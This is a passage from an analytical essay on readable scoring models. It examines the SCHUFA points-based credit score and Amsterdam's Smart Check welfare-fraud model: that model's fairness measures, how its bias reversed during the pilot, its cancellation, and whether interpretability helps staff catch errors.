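| SCHUFA on inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) |
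| SCHUFA on inquiries from outside banking in the past 12 months | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) |

Huertas adds that a settled default is worth 135 points after one year and 152 after two. Someone whose file wrongly includes a default marked as settled last month can therefore work out that the error lowers their score by 164 points. SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score while a default is unsettled.

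This shows which inputs moved the score, and how far, better than any Shapley chart, because it is exact and needs no special software. But people can't calculate whether a particular lender will accept them, since the lender chooses its own threshold and may use other information. The points also don't show why a default should lower the score by 164 points instead of 100. SCHUFA says the new score still predicts well and that its customers' tests confirm this, but Huertas gives no accuracy figures.

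BIIA, a trade association, reports more than 900,000 new registrations with SCHUFA and its partner bonify in the first five weeks. This shows that people were interested, but not that they understood the score or accepted it.

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses complaints from March to May 2026. They came from consumers, not officials, and the federation chose striking cases, so they can't show how common the problems are. Some people still didn't understand why their score had fallen and got only general answers when they asked.

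Others knew exactly why they had lost points and thought the reason shouldn't count. One complained of losing points for switching providers to save money, and another asked what their home had to do with their finances. Someone who tried to correct the record of how long they had lived at their address had to buy an official certificate first.

According to the consumer finance site Biallo, SCHUFA says age is not a criterion, but a 22-year-old complained that his short contract and address histories counted against him anyway. A clear list of points makes this objection easy to raise, but someone still has to decide whether it is valid.

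### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Starting in 2019, Amsterdam tried to build a readable model for welfare applications, called Smart Check. In the existing process, caseworkers sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could ask for bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the model to reduce investigations while finding a greater proportion of applications with errors.

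Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcode that could stand in for them. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

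Staff received a label, "investigation-worthy" or not. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, states that the algorithm made clear which data had led to the label, but doesn't describe what appeared on the screen. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed an investigation, a second carried it out, and someone from the income department made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model hadn't flagged. The city trained them to use the model's information and wrote instructions to discourage them from trusting it too much.

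The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other features but continued with the project.

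It then tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The results depended on the measure of fairness used. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
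| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To correct the bias, it retrained the model with less weight on past cases in which non-Western applicants had needed investigation and more weight on cases in which they had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. This nearly removed the difference between the two groups on the city's chosen measure, but it made the model treat parents worse.

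The pilot ran on live applications in 2023, though accounts of the exact months differ. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

| Process | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| Original model | non-Dutch | men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | little difference | men |
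| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | women |

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Openresearch.amsterdam writes that it seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports' account seems more reliable because it is more detailed and draws on results that the city supplied. Both report that the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

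The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to Pulitzer Center. The city returned to its caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought this avoided the real problem.

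### What being able to read the model contributed

The Participation Council could argue about the inputs because there were few enough to discuss. But it needed only a list of them, and a boosted-tree model with the same inputs would have had the same list. The curves could have shown more, such as whether having more assets raised or lowered the score.

The curves couldn't show the bias because nationality and gender weren't in the model. The city found the bias by comparing results between groups, which works equally well with a model that nobody can read. Nobody could have predicted from the curves alone that the bias would change direction when a different set of people applied.

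The curves may also have looked reasonable while the scores were too high. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the true shares were 50% in training and 7% among new applicants, and the two groups were otherwise similar. The model's starting value would then be too high by about 2.6 on the log-odds scale, and an application scored 0.56 would have only a 9% chance of needing investigation. The model would flag far too many people even if every curve were correct and easy to read.

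Lighthouse Reports also suspected that the threshold was too low for this reason, and noted that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced needless investigations, but not necessarily the difference between groups.

Using a different type of model also couldn't resolve the council's main objection, that the city shouldn't score every applicant to find a few dishonest ones. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also questioned whether it was legitimate to judge people by data on past behaviour, a doubt someone could share even if they fully understood all 15 of the model's features.

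### Do people use readable models better?

With a readable model, officials can accurately explain how a score was reached, but they may be no better at noticing when the model is wrong. In the British trial, seeing a single tree's exact rule made members of the public worse at recognising faulty logic. Caseworkers might do better because they know more about the people they assess.

Räz didn't test the Swiss model with caseworkers or jobseekers. He cites research in which caseworkers said it was important to be able to explain and justify predictions to clients, and a Polish case in which caseworkers disengaged from a profiling tool. These are good reasons to expect staff to prefer a readable model, but staff could prefer a model without correcting its mistakes.

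Two Swiss trials that Räz describes show that caseworkers' opinion of a tool can differ from its effect on employment. In a trial across 21 employment offices, few caseworkers accepted a profiling tool, and it had no significant effect on whether people found work. In the canton of Fribourg, caseworkers also rated the tool poorly, but people returned to work faster. Neither trial compared a readable model with an opaque one.

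In Amsterdam, an enforcement employee checked every application that Smart Check flagged, so the city could have learned how often a person caught the model's errors. Lighthouse Reports gives the model's errors but not how many this employee caught. An agency running a similar pilot could record each disagreement between staff and the model, along with its outcome, and show half the staff the curves and the other half only the label. If both groups corrected the same share of wrong labels, the agency would know that the curves had made the model easier to explain but not easier to challenge.
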